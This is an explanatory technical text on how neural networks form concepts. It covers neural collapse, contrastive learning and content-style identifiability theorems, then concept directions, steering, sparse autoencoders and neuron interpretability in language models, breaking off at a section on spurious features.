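Collapse can make a network harder to reuse for another task. In the extreme case, suppose someone trains a network to separate chairs from tables until every chair has the same vector, and later wants it to separate armchairs from stools. No classifier that receives only those vectors can do this, because its input is the same for both. In practice some differences survive, especially in new pictures and earlier layers. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is gradual and begins before the network has stopped making mistakes on its training pictures, so stopping early preserves more detail but does not avoid collapse altogether.

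A more recent survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), links neural collapse to the number of adjustable weights, the choice of loss and the training method. It distinguishes neural collapse from model collapse, in which generative models get worse from training on model-generated data, and calls the structure that neural collapse produces often beneficial. That assessment is fair for a network that will only sort things into its original classes, but the 2022 experiments are a reason to expect the opposite for a network reused to draw finer distinctions.

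### Variation that matters

Whether a difference is irrelevant depends on the task. In the board game Go, rotating the board by 90 degrees doesn't change the strength of a position, so a program can ignore the board's orientation. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used convolutional networks, and Buckner credits part of its success to their ability to recognise patterns across rotations, reflections and small shifts.

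A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9. If *f* is invariant under half-turns, then *f*(9) = *f*(6), and no later layer can distinguish the two digits.

If *f* is exactly invariant to small turns, it is also invariant to large ones. Suppose *f* gives the same result for any picture and the same picture turned by 20°. Applying this nine times shows that *f* also gives the same result for a picture turned by 180°. A program that reads digits must treat a slightly tilted 6 like an upright one, but not an upside-down 6, so it needs something weaker than exact invariance. This supports Buckner's choice of a tolerance that comes in degrees.

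Engineers can make a network tolerate slight tilts by adding slightly tilted copies of each digit to the training examples under the original label. But the network learns to tolerate only the kinds of change that appear in the copies. Convolution makes a network tolerant of shifts but not of rotation, and a network trained only on upright chairs may fail to recognise one lying on its side.

Mathematical concepts require invariance under many more changes. The number of things in a set, for example, is the same in whatever order they are arranged, and ten things can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. A unit that adds its inputs with equal weights represents this invariance easily, because its output is the same for every order, but it is harder to discover that order never matters for sets of any size. Buckner concedes that a convolutional network may need additional components to discover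 mathematical properties by itself.

For everyday objects, someone still has to decide which changes a network should ignore. People who label pictures do this indirectly when they put a chair's front and back views in the same class. Engineers can also do it without naming any classes, by training the network on pairs of pictures that differ only in ways that should not matter.

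## Learning what two views of the same thing share

Contrastive learning trains a network on pairs of views of the same thing. A view can be an altered copy of a picture, a recording from another sensor, or a caption. Such pairs are easy to make, because two altered copies of one photograph show the same object even if nobody has labelled it. Training makes the representations of two views of the same thing more similar and the representations of different things less similar.

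Pushing the vectors of different pictures apart is necessary because a network trained only to match two views of the same picture could give every picture the same vector.

### Picking out the partner

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, describe a well-known system called SimCLR. It works in four steps:

1. Take a batch of photographs and make two copies of each. Crop each copy at random, enlarge it to the original size, distort its colours and blur it.
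2. Pass every copy through a convolutional network, which produces a vector, and then through a small extra network called the projection head, which produces a shorter one.
3. For each copy, calculate how probable it is that the system would pick out its partner from all the other copies in the batch.
4. Adjust the weights to make the correct choice more probable.

The third step uses a loss called InfoNCE, which comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives it in this form, shown here for a single copy:

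*L* = −ln [ e<sup>*s*(*u*, *v*<sub>0</sub>)/*τ*</sup> / ( e<sup>*s*(*u*, *v*<sub>0</sub>)/*τ*</sup> + e<sup>*s*(*u*, *v*<sub>1</sub>)/*τ*</sup> + … + e<sup>*s*(*u*, *v<sub>K</sub>*)/*τ*</sup> ) ]

Here *u* is the vector for the copy, *v*<sub>0</sub> is the vector for its partner (the positive), and *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v<sub>K</sub>* are the vectors for *K* views of other pictures (the negatives). The function *s* is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The temperature *τ* is a positive number, and lowering it makes differences in similarity count for more. The fraction in square brackets is the probability of picking the partner.

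Suppose *u* is (1, 0), its partner is (0.8, 0.6), and the two negatives are (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their similarities to *u* are 0.8, 0 and −0.6. With a temperature of 0.5, the exponentials are e<sup>1.6</sup> = 4.95, e<sup>0</sup> = 1 and e<sup>−1.2</sup> = 0.30. The probability of picking the partner is 4.95/6.25, or 0.79, and the loss is −ln 0.79, or about 0.23. Giving every picture the same vector would lower the probability to 1/3 and raise the loss to 1.10.

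To test SimCLR, Chen and colleagues discarded the projection head, froze the rest of the network and used labels to train a simple classifier on its output. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, their largest network reached 76.5% accuracy. That matched a standard network trained with labels from the start, though SimCLR's network had about fifteen times as many weights.

Locke's child compares different people, whereas SimCLR compares two altered copies of the same photograph. If a batch contains photographs of two dogs, the loss pushes them apart. Yet photographs of dogs still end up close enough together for a simple classifier to find them. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) offers an explanation. Crops from two photographs of dogs may both show little except fur, and distorting the colours can make brown fur look like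 grey fur. Altered copies of different dogs can then be nearly identical, which makes them hard for a network to separate. In a simplified case, adding colour distortion to cropping halves the smallest distance between copies of different images of the same class. The paper cites accuracies of 18.8% for colour distortion alone and 56.3% for colour distortion with cropping.

### Content and style

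Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved a theorem that makes "drop the differences and keep what is common" precise. They suppose that some process *f* produces each picture from two groups of hidden variables, content *c* and style *s*, and that the learner receives only the pictures. Two views of the same thing share their content but can differ in style, so the first view is *f*(*c*, *s*) and the second is *f*(*c*, *s*′). For photographs of fruit, the content might include size and shape, and the style might include position and lighting.

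The theorem needs these conditions:

- Different combinations of content and style always produce different pictures, and both *f* and its inverse are smooth.
- The variables are continuous, and practically every combination of their values can occur.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing between the views, and when it changes it can take any value close to the old one.
- The learner's representation contains exactly as many numbers as there are content variables.

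Style may depend on content, as when apples tend to appear against leaves and bananas on kitchen tables. Earlier theorems of this kind usually required the hidden variables to be independent.

The learner is a smooth function *g* that turns a picture into numbers between 0 and 1. It minimises the average of

‖*g*(first view) − *g*(second view)‖² − *H*,

where the first part is the squared distance between the two representations and *H* is the entropy of the representations, which is highest when they are spread evenly over the available range. The theorem states that any *g* with the lowest possible total satisfies *g*(picture) = *h*(*c*) for some invertible function *h*. The representation then contains all the information about content and none about style, apart from what the content itself reveals about style.

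A single content variable *c*, spread evenly from 0 to 1, is enough to show how the proof works. Setting *g* equal to *c* gives both views the same number and spreads the numbers evenly, so no *g* can do better on either part. Any other *g* with the lowest total must therefore do equally well on both. If *g* also depended on style, as (*c* + *s*)/2 does, changing *s* would change the output. The third condition guarantees that *s* changes in this way in some pairs, so the two views would not always match. The best *g* can therefore depend only on content.

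The proof must still show that *g* keeps all the content. A constant such as 0.5 would match perfectly, but its values would not be spread out. A fold such as |2*c* − 1| is harder to exclude because it spreads its values evenly, even though it gives 0.2 and 0.8 the same value. The theorem excludes it because it has a sharp corner at 0.5. A smooth fold would have to flatten where it turns, crowding the values there. But two thresholding units can compute |2*c* − 1| exactly, so the theorem does not strictly cover networks built from such units.

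Even where the theorem applies, recovering the content "up to an invertible function" leaves many possible representations. If the content consists of a fruit's weight and sweetness, the learner might produce one number that rises with both and another that rises with weight and falls with sweetness. Both properties can be recovered from these numbers, but neither number represents weight alone. The theorem guarantees that the learner separates what the views share from what they do not, but not that it separates the shared properties from each other.

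Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with five content and five style variables, which they scrambled with a randomly chosen network. They trained a second network with InfoNCE and tried to predict the original variables from its output. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, content scored between 0.98 and 1.00 in all four versions of the experiment. Style scored 0.07 or less when all the variables were independent, and 0.80 when style depended on content. The 0.80 is compatible with the theorem, since content then predicts much of the style. In the remaining version, the variables depended on one another only within each group, and style scored 0.37. Since content doesn't predict style in that version, the network must have kept some style information.

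They also took the theorem to explain why InfoNCE works so well, because the loss comes to reward matching and even spread as the number of negatives grows. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more careful about this step in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*. They point out that InfoNCE and the simpler objective in the proofs may have different best solutions, and they claim guarantees only for the simpler one. They also prove only that, in their own setting, the representation is invertible in a small region around almost every point. That guarantee would allow the fold, which is invertible on each half of its range.

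### How the alterations decide the concept

Content is whatever the alterations leave unchanged, so whoever chooses the alterations also chooses what the network will keep. If the two copies always differ in colour, colour counts as style and the network learns to ignore it. This helps the network recognise dogs, which can be black or brown, but makes it harder to tell ripe strawberries from unripe ones, which may have the same size and shape.

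Chen and colleagues found that raising the strength of colour distortion from one eighth to full increased SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change reduced the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%.

The harm appears in tasks where colour matters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, found that stronger colour distortion left less information about colour in the representation and lowered accuracy in recognising flowers and food. They then also trained the network to predict the differences in how the two copies had been cropped and recoloured, which requires it to keep those details. In one set of experiments, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 72.2% on flowers and from 34.0% to 41.6% on food. Some of the gain may come from the cropping information.

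Other alterations involve similar trade-offs. According to *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022), colour changes help a network recognise most ImageNet categories but make flowers harder to recognise, while rotation does the opposite. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested how well a classifier could tell which of four orientations a picture was in. Adding rotation to the alterations cut its accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3%, where guessing would give 25%. It also reduced accuracy at recognising objects from 81.0% to 79.4%. To address this, they gave the network several outputs, each ignoring every alteration except one. With rotation included, that network scored 65.2% on orientation and 80.2% on objects.

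SimCLR discards less than the theorem might suggest, because most of the loss happens in the projection head. When Chen and colleagues added rotation to the alterations, a classifier could identify the rotation 67.6% of the time from the vector before the projection head, but only 25.6% from the vector after it. The system thus retains the detail while ignoring it, as the networks that Buckner discusses do with position.

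An alteration may also affect more than its designers intended. Von Kügelgen and colleagues created pictures of seven kinds of object, including teapots, cows and dragons, with known positions, rotations and hues. The table shows how well they could recover three properties after training with different alterations. The score for kind of object is the share of correct answers, and the other two scores use the 0-to-1 scale described above.

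| alteration | kind of object | object's hue | background hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| large crops | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| both | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Neither alteration changes the kind of object shown, such as a cow or a teapot, so the kind of object should count as content in every row. When the researchers changed the hidden hues or positions directly, instead of altering the finished pictures, they recovered the kind of object perfectly. They suggest that altering the finished pictures breaks the theorem's conditions. Distorting a picture's colours, for example, produces colour combinations that changing a single hue never would.

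Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) propose in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* that the two views should share all the information the task requires and as little else as possible. They illustrate the danger of ignoring too little with Jorge Luis Borges's character Funes, whose memory is so perfect that it bothers him that a dog seen from the side should have the same name as the same dog seen from the front a minute later. Ignoring too much is also a problem, since a network that ignored the time of day could not classify photographs by it. The rule is sensible when the task is known in advance, but for a network intended for many tasks, the general problem of which shared features count remains.

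*Feature Dropout* (2022) questions whether invariance fully explains why altering pictures helps. Researchers who wanted a network to ignore colour could convert every picture to grey, but they usually don't, because colour is useful for many tasks. Distorting colour at random must therefore have another benefit, and a likely one is that it stops the network from relying on colour alone.

### When an easy feature crowds out a harder one

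Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours. Chen and colleagues found that the distribution of colours was enough to distinguish one image from another, so a network trained only on crops can match them by colour without learning anything about shape. This is called feature suppression, in which the network learns an easy feature that the views share and neglects the others.

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) measured the effect with pictures of two handwritten digits. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and they varied the size of the other. Both digits appeared in both views, so both were content. After training, they tested how well a classifier could identify the 20-pixel digit from the representation.

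| width of the other digit | 20 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained with labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

At the higher temperature, SimCLR was barely better than an untrained network at recognizing the small digit, but it still recognized the large digit with over 99% accuracy.

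Once one feature is enough to find the partner, learning a second barely lowers the loss. Picking one picture out of 1,024 takes at most 10 bits of information, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. If both copies of a picture carried the same random 20-bit number, that number would almost always identify the partner, and the network could match the copies without using the picture. When Chen, Luo and Li attached such random bits to pictures of digits, a few bits were enough to make accuracy drop sharply. Larger batches are not a practical remedy, since each extra bit roughly doubles the batch size needed. The random bits did much less harm to a generative model, which has to reconstruct the whole picture.

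Tian and colleagues found suppression in videos of a digit moving over a photograph. When the two views shared only the digit, a classifier misidentified it 16.8% of the time. When they also shared the background, the error rose to 88.2%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. The theorem implies that the best representation would contain both the digit and the background. But it assumes unlimited data, a perfect measure of spread and a representation of the right length, and describes only the best solution, which training may never reach.

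Some remedies make the task harder to solve with the easy feature alone. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) reports that when negatives are easy to tell from the partner, networks represent colour well and shape and texture badly. With harder negatives and a lower temperature, they represent shape and texture better but colour worse. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that an easy irrelevant feature can suppress the one that defines the class when the representation has too few dimensions, and finds that adding dimensions reduces the problem. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) trains in stages, each of which learns new features while preserving the earlier ones. Unlike the other two approaches, this does not require guessing beforehand how hard to make the task or how many dimensions to use.

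### Captions and other senses

A caption can serve as the second view of a picture, as in CLIP, a widely used OpenAI system that learned from pictures and their captions. The caption writer then does much to determine which features the two views share. Cai and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a large black cat whose caption calls the cat red and does not mention its size. If captions regularly omit size and often get colour wrong, their theorem implies that the best representation keeps shape and drops size and colour, even though both are visible in the photograph.

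Whether this is a defect again depends on the task. Cai and colleagues recommend complete captions when a task needs every detail, but note that omissions can help when a network should ignore features that vary between settings. Their result also means that a network trained this way may fail to learn features so obvious that people leave them out of captions.

Training leaves in some visual detail that the captions omit. *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* (2025) argues that this detail causes errors in a system that writes captions, which might mistake one tree for many. Adding a training term that favors closer matches between pictures and text raised a standard caption score from 91.7 to 92.6. The share of searches that found the right caption for a picture fell from 64.2% to 63.9%, which is within the margin of error.

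With more than two views, a learner can compare different combinations of them. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, give the example of a patient who has an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test, each of which reveals only part of the patient's condition. They prove that, under conditions like those above, a learner can recover whatever any chosen set of views has in common. In their worked example, six hidden variables affect four views:

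| view | variables that affect it |
|---|---|
| first | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| second | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| third | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| fourth | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

The first two views share variables 1, 2, 3 and 5, the first three share 1, 2 and 3, and all four share only 1 and 2. Formal concept analysis performs the same operation on a table of animals and features, but here the learner receives only the views and has to work out the variables. No choice of views separates variable 1 from variable 2, because they always occur together.

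Several papers from 2026 relax these requirements. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* gives conditions under which a learner can recover each variable separately, including those that only some of the views share. *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* deals with data that come only in pairs, such as pictures with text and text with sound, because complete sets of matching recordings are hard to collect.

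*Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) keeps the private part of each view in a separate representation, so a later task can still use it. Its guarantee for the shared part holds only in the limit of infinitely many negative examples. Any experiment uses a finite number, so an easy feature can still be enough to identify the matching view.

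## Concepts as shared directions inside language models

Developers train language models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. This training uses no labels or matching views, and nobody specifies which concepts to learn. To find out whether a model has formed a concept such as *polite*, researchers examine the vectors the trained model computes as it processes text.

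Researchers who study concepts inside language models usually assume the linear representation hypothesis. As *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) states it, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's vectors, and how far a vector extends in that direction measures the concept's strength. This strength need not match people's judgements of typicality, which language models' vectors often reflect poorly.

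### Averaging and subtracting

The simplest way to find a direction is to take the difference of means. Researchers give the model some texts that have a trait and some that lack it, average the vectors for each group, and subtract one average from the other.

| | with the trait | without the trait |
|---|---|---|
| first text | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| second text | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| third text | (5, 2) | (2, 2) |
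| average | (4, 1) | (1, 1) |

The difference between the two averages is (3, 0). The texts with the trait share a high first number, which remains after the subtraction. The second number varies within each group but averages 1 in both, so it cancels. Features common to all the texts, such as being in English, cancel too.

With few examples, the cancellation is often incomplete. If the last text without the trait were (2, 5), that group's second number would average 2 and the difference would be (3, −1).

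The difference-of-means method is close to the common-feature account, but a feature can remain after averaging even if some members lack it, as in a prototype. The method also needs texts without the trait, whereas Find-S can learn *bird* from birds alone. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark for methods that find concepts in language models, describes the difference of means as surprisingly effective for controlling and erasing concepts.

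A direction could separate the two groups without the model using it for anything. Researchers therefore change the vectors while the model is running and see whether its output changes. Adding (3, 0) to (1, 1), for example, gives (4, 1), the average for texts with the trait. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the direction that separates one language from another, also gives a formula for removing a direction:

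*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* − *μ*) · *d*) *d*

Here *h* is the vector, *d* is the direction scaled to length 1, and *μ* is an average vector. In the example, *d* is (1, 0) and the average of all six vectors is (2.5, 1). The formula turns both (5, 2) and (2, 2) into (2.5, 2). The two groups become the same three vectors, so later layers can no longer separate them. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, and traces of the trait may survive in other directions.

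Any large enough change to a model's vectors will affect its output, so as a control, *Steering the Language Axis* adds random vectors of the same length. If these produced the same effect, the direction would have no special connection to the concept.

### Separating and steering

The direction that best separates two groups is not always the best one for changing the model's output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains this with a standard classifier that corrects the difference of means for how the numbers vary together within each group. In the example, the two numbers tend to rise together, and the corrected direction is (4, −3). Four times the first number minus three times the second gives scores of 9, 16 and 14 for the texts with the trait, and 1, 0 and 2 for the others. The first number alone separates the groups much less clearly, with 3, 4 and 5 against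 1, 0 and 2. But adding (4, −3) to a vector would also lower its second number, which is unrelated to the trait.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a large gap between how well a direction separated cases and how well it steered a Llama model given conflicting instructions. A direction computed from group averages separated the cases best, but steering with it scored only 0.156 on the measure of success and made the model refuse requests and repeat itself. Steering with the average of several trained classifiers scored 0.530.

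Steering experiments can also miss a confound, a difference between the groups other than the intended one. Suppose all the polite texts are long and all the rude ones are short. If a third number records length, the difference of means might be (3, 0, 2). Adding it makes the output more polite, so the test seems to succeed, but it also makes the output longer. More examples of the same kind will not help, because the groups will still differ in length. The researchers need some short polite texts and some long rude ones. Training a model on a narrow set of examples can also change its behaviour more broadly than intended.

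### Why prediction might produce directions

It is not obvious why learning to predict words should turn concepts into directions. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a theorem that could explain it. They suppose that text comes from hidden concepts, each with a limited number of possible values. They also assume that the text almost determines those values and that the model has learned to predict as well as possible. Under some further conditions, the model's vector for a text *x* is approximately

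*A* [log *P*(*c* | *x*)] + *b*

The square brackets contain a list of the log probabilities of each combination *c* of concept values, given the text. *A* is a fixed table of weights and *b* is a fixed vector. On this account, changing one concept while keeping the others the same moves the vector in a consistent direction. For example, the difference between the vectors for "men" and "women" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen".

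This guarantee is stronger than the one von Kügelgen and colleagues proved for pairs of views, which allowed any invertible function, even a nonlinear one. But *A* can still mix concepts, so the theorem does not identify which direction belongs to which concept. Researchers need labelled examples or some other way to find the directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

The difference of means can only find concepts that someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead searches for recurring directions without labels. It is a small network, trained on another model's vectors, that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each vector from a few of them. For a vector *x*, it computes an activation *f<sub>i</sub>*, which is zero or positive, for each direction *d<sub>i</sub>* of length 1. Leaving aside a constant, the rebuilt vector is

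*x̂* = *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f<sub>m</sub>d<sub>m</sub>*

and training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f<sub>m</sub>*).

The first part measures the error in the rebuilt vector. The second part penalises activations, so the autoencoder uses few directions at a time, and a larger *λ* makes the penalty stronger. Since the dictionary holds a limited number of directions, a direction is worth including only if it helps to rebuild many vectors. Researchers treat each direction as a feature and work out what it means from the texts that activate it.

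Suppose a model represents dogs as (1, 1), cats as (1, −1) and all other animals as (1, 0), and that *λ* is 0.1. If the dictionary has room for only one direction, the autoencoder will learn (1, 0), a general animal feature. It will then reconstruct every animal as roughly (1, 0). The loss for each dog or cat will be about 1.10, nearly all of it from reconstruction error. With room for three directions, the autoencoder can add (0.71, 0.71) for dogs and (0.71, −0.71) for cats, which reduces the loss for each to about 0.14. When a larger dictionary breaks a general feature into narrower ones like this, it is called splitting.

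The general feature is still in the dictionary, but it is now active only for animals other than dogs. The autoencoder could have kept it active for dogs too and added (0, 1) for whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. But each dog would then need two activations of about 1, for a penalty of about 0.20 instead of 0.14. Because every dog is an animal, the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by including *animal* in the direction for dogs and leaving the general feature inactive. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues named this absorption. In one of their examples, a feature for words that start with S was inactive on the word "short", which had its own feature.

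Splitting and absorption make it hard to read a tree of concepts from a dictionary. In Porphyry's tree, the extension of *dog* lies inside the extension of *animal*, but in the dictionary above the two features are never active together. Someone who used the animal feature to find texts about animals would miss the ones about dogs. The dictionary's size and the value of *λ* also affect whether the autoencoder finds *animal* or *dog*, so neither level of the tree is more correct than the other.

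Despite this, the model may still have the general concept. In the example, the vector for a dog still has a first number of 1, like that of every other animal, and the difference of means between animals and other things could recover the concept. Sparse autoencoders can find features that look meaningful even in networks with random weights, so finding such features does not prove that a model has learned concepts. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing an autoencoder's features with classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is a good check for concepts that have labels.

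### The geometry of a hierarchy

Researchers have also looked for the hierarchy of concepts in the vectors themselves. Kiho Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that the vector for *animal* should be at right angles to the difference between the vectors for *dog* and *animal*, because making a text about animals more specifically about dogs should not change how strongly it is about animals. In the example above, *animal* is (1, 0) and *dog* is (1, 1), so the difference is (0, 1), which is at right angles to *animal*. A narrower concept is then the broader one plus something independent, much as each step down Porphyry's tree adds a distinguishing feature.

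Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and Llama models, and reported that the geometry broadly matched their prediction. They measured angles with a causal inner product, a way of multiplying vectors that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently.

Right angles are weak evidence of a hierarchy, however, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. Take *n* unrelated words, such as "dog", "Tuesday" and "gravel", whose vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. Let *m* be their average and *v* any one of them. Then *v* · *m* and *m* · *m* both equal 1/*n*, so *m* · (*v* − *m*) = 0. The average of an arbitrary group therefore has the same relation to its members as *animal* should have to *dog*. A more informative test is to estimate the vector for *animal*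 from some animals and see whether it fits others. Park and colleagues also ran this kind of test, and the held-out words fitted much better than random ones.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes interventions on such vectors, intended to change a model's answer from one concept to another at the same level of a hierarchy. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the proposed method scored 0.56 for producing the intended change, compared with 0.35 for a standard classifier's direction and 0.16 for averaging. It also made 21% of previously correct answers about a third concept wrong, compared with 19% for the classifier's direction and 6% for averaging. A stronger disturbance may partly explain the method's advantage over averaging, but probably not its advantage over the classifier's direction, which made nearly as many answers wrong.

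### What individual neurons do

Researchers turned to autoencoders because the model's neurons, the units in the layers that process each token separately, seemed too confusing to study. Anthropic (2023) gave the standard example, a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which unrelated features share a neuron because the network has more features than neurons.

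In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars. If so, the neuron was responding to a shared feature that the researchers had overlooked.

Cammarata also examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately. By a preliminary estimate, roughly 90% have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are still unexplained.

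A single job need not correspond to a single common feature, though. One of Cammarata's neurons first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but the result is more like Wittgenstein's thread of overlapping fibres than Locke's idea of whiteness. Citing Murphy and Medin, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues acknowledge in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that whether this counts as one concept is partly a matter of choice.

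Tigges and colleagues therefore tested whether a short description of a neuron was enough to predict its behaviour. Given the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because, if a neuron responds to Colorado, for example, few random passages will be about Colorado. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

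Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron makes "John" a more likely next word both in a text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts have little in common except the word that should come next. This resembles Hull's later theory, in which a shared response unites otherwise unlike things.

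In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions, and Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still describe neurons as serving several features depending on the context. Even so, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering models, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples for detecting harmful text.

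A whole model may be hard to describe even if most of its neurons are easy to describe. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

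*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. But in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) still expects features to overlap in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Researchers often take their directions from that vector, so they may still need autoencoders or another way to separate features there.

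Cammarata also trained versions of the image network that differed in size by a factor of 300. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific kinds. This looks like splitting in an autoencoder, but it happens in the network itself. So a small network may learn general concepts instead of specific ones. This raises the question of whether a network of fixed size also learns general concepts before specific ones.

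### Verb classes before individual verbs

Locke thought that children start with ideas of particular people and form general ideas later. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested whether GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, similarly learns individual verbs before classes of verbs. "Give" and "go" belong to different classes because one expects a recipient, such as "public" or "family", after "give to the", and a place, such as "airport", after "go to the". If the model learned one verb at a time, verbs of the same class should come to differ from one another before the two classes emerge.

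Jian and Manning used 450 versions of the model saved during training. For each verb, they averaged the model's predictions for the word after "to the" over many sentences. They measured how much the averages differed between verbs using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

Early in training, the model made nearly the same predictions for every verb. Its predictions for the 35 verbs like "give" then separated from those for the 36 verbs like "go" about 50 steps before predictions within either class began to differ, a short lead in a run of 400,000 steps. For two smaller classes, verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", the differences between and within classes appeared at the same time. Predictions for verbs in the same class kept diverging until the end of training.

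For comparison, they built a simple learner that counts which words occur near each verb. In this learner, individual verbs diverged first, because of chance patterns in its few early examples. The verb classes became clear only later, when more data made verbs like "give" resemble one another. The order in GPT-2 therefore does not follow from the text alone.

A second experiment, on grammar, had a confound. Jian and Manning compared phrases such as "the person that they sold the land to" with phrases such as "the person thinks that they sold the land to". The model's predictions for the two kinds separated suspiciously early. All phrases of the second kind contained "thinks", and the early separation shrank when they varied that verb.

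GPT-2 may learn the classes so early because it uses the same weights for all verbs. An adjustment that makes places more likely after "go to the" can improve predictions for all 36 verbs like "go", while an adjustment for "flee" alone helps only when "flee" appears. The counting learner is a rather weak comparison because it keeps a separate tally for each verb, so what it learns about "go" cannot affect its predictions for "walk". An exemplar model that remembers particular sentences but also generalises to similar ones might learn the classes early too.

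The results are consistent with Locke's view that general ideas come from particulars, since every sentence in GPT-2's training data was a particular sentence and nobody built the verb classes into the model. But they count against the assumption that a learner must first represent particular things separately and then remove the differences. GPT-2 began by treating all verbs alike, then learned to distinguish the classes, and later learned more about individual verbs. This is more like moving down Porphyry's tree, adding features at each step, than moving up it.

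Even so, "go" is a general word with many uses, not a particular in Locke's sense, so the experiment compares broad classes with narrow ones. The experiment also used only one small model and English text, although three training runs gave the same pattern. Jian and Manning conclude only that learning in this order is possible, not that children do it. A child may have more reason than the model to learn about individuals first, because a baby sees its mother every day, while "flee" is only one of many verbs in GPT-2's training text.

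## When the examples share the wrong feature

In Jian and Manning's experiment on grammar, every phrase of one kind contained "thinks", so a model could tell the two kinds apart without learning the grammar. Any learner that relies on shared features runs this risk. A feature is spurious for a concept if the training examples of the concept share it and it helps distinguish them from the other examples, but it does not belong to the concept. A shared feature that does not help distinguish them is harmless. All cows weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, but so do camels, so that feature does not help a network tell cows from camels, whereas the grass that the cows stand on may help a lot.

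### The grass rule and the cow rule

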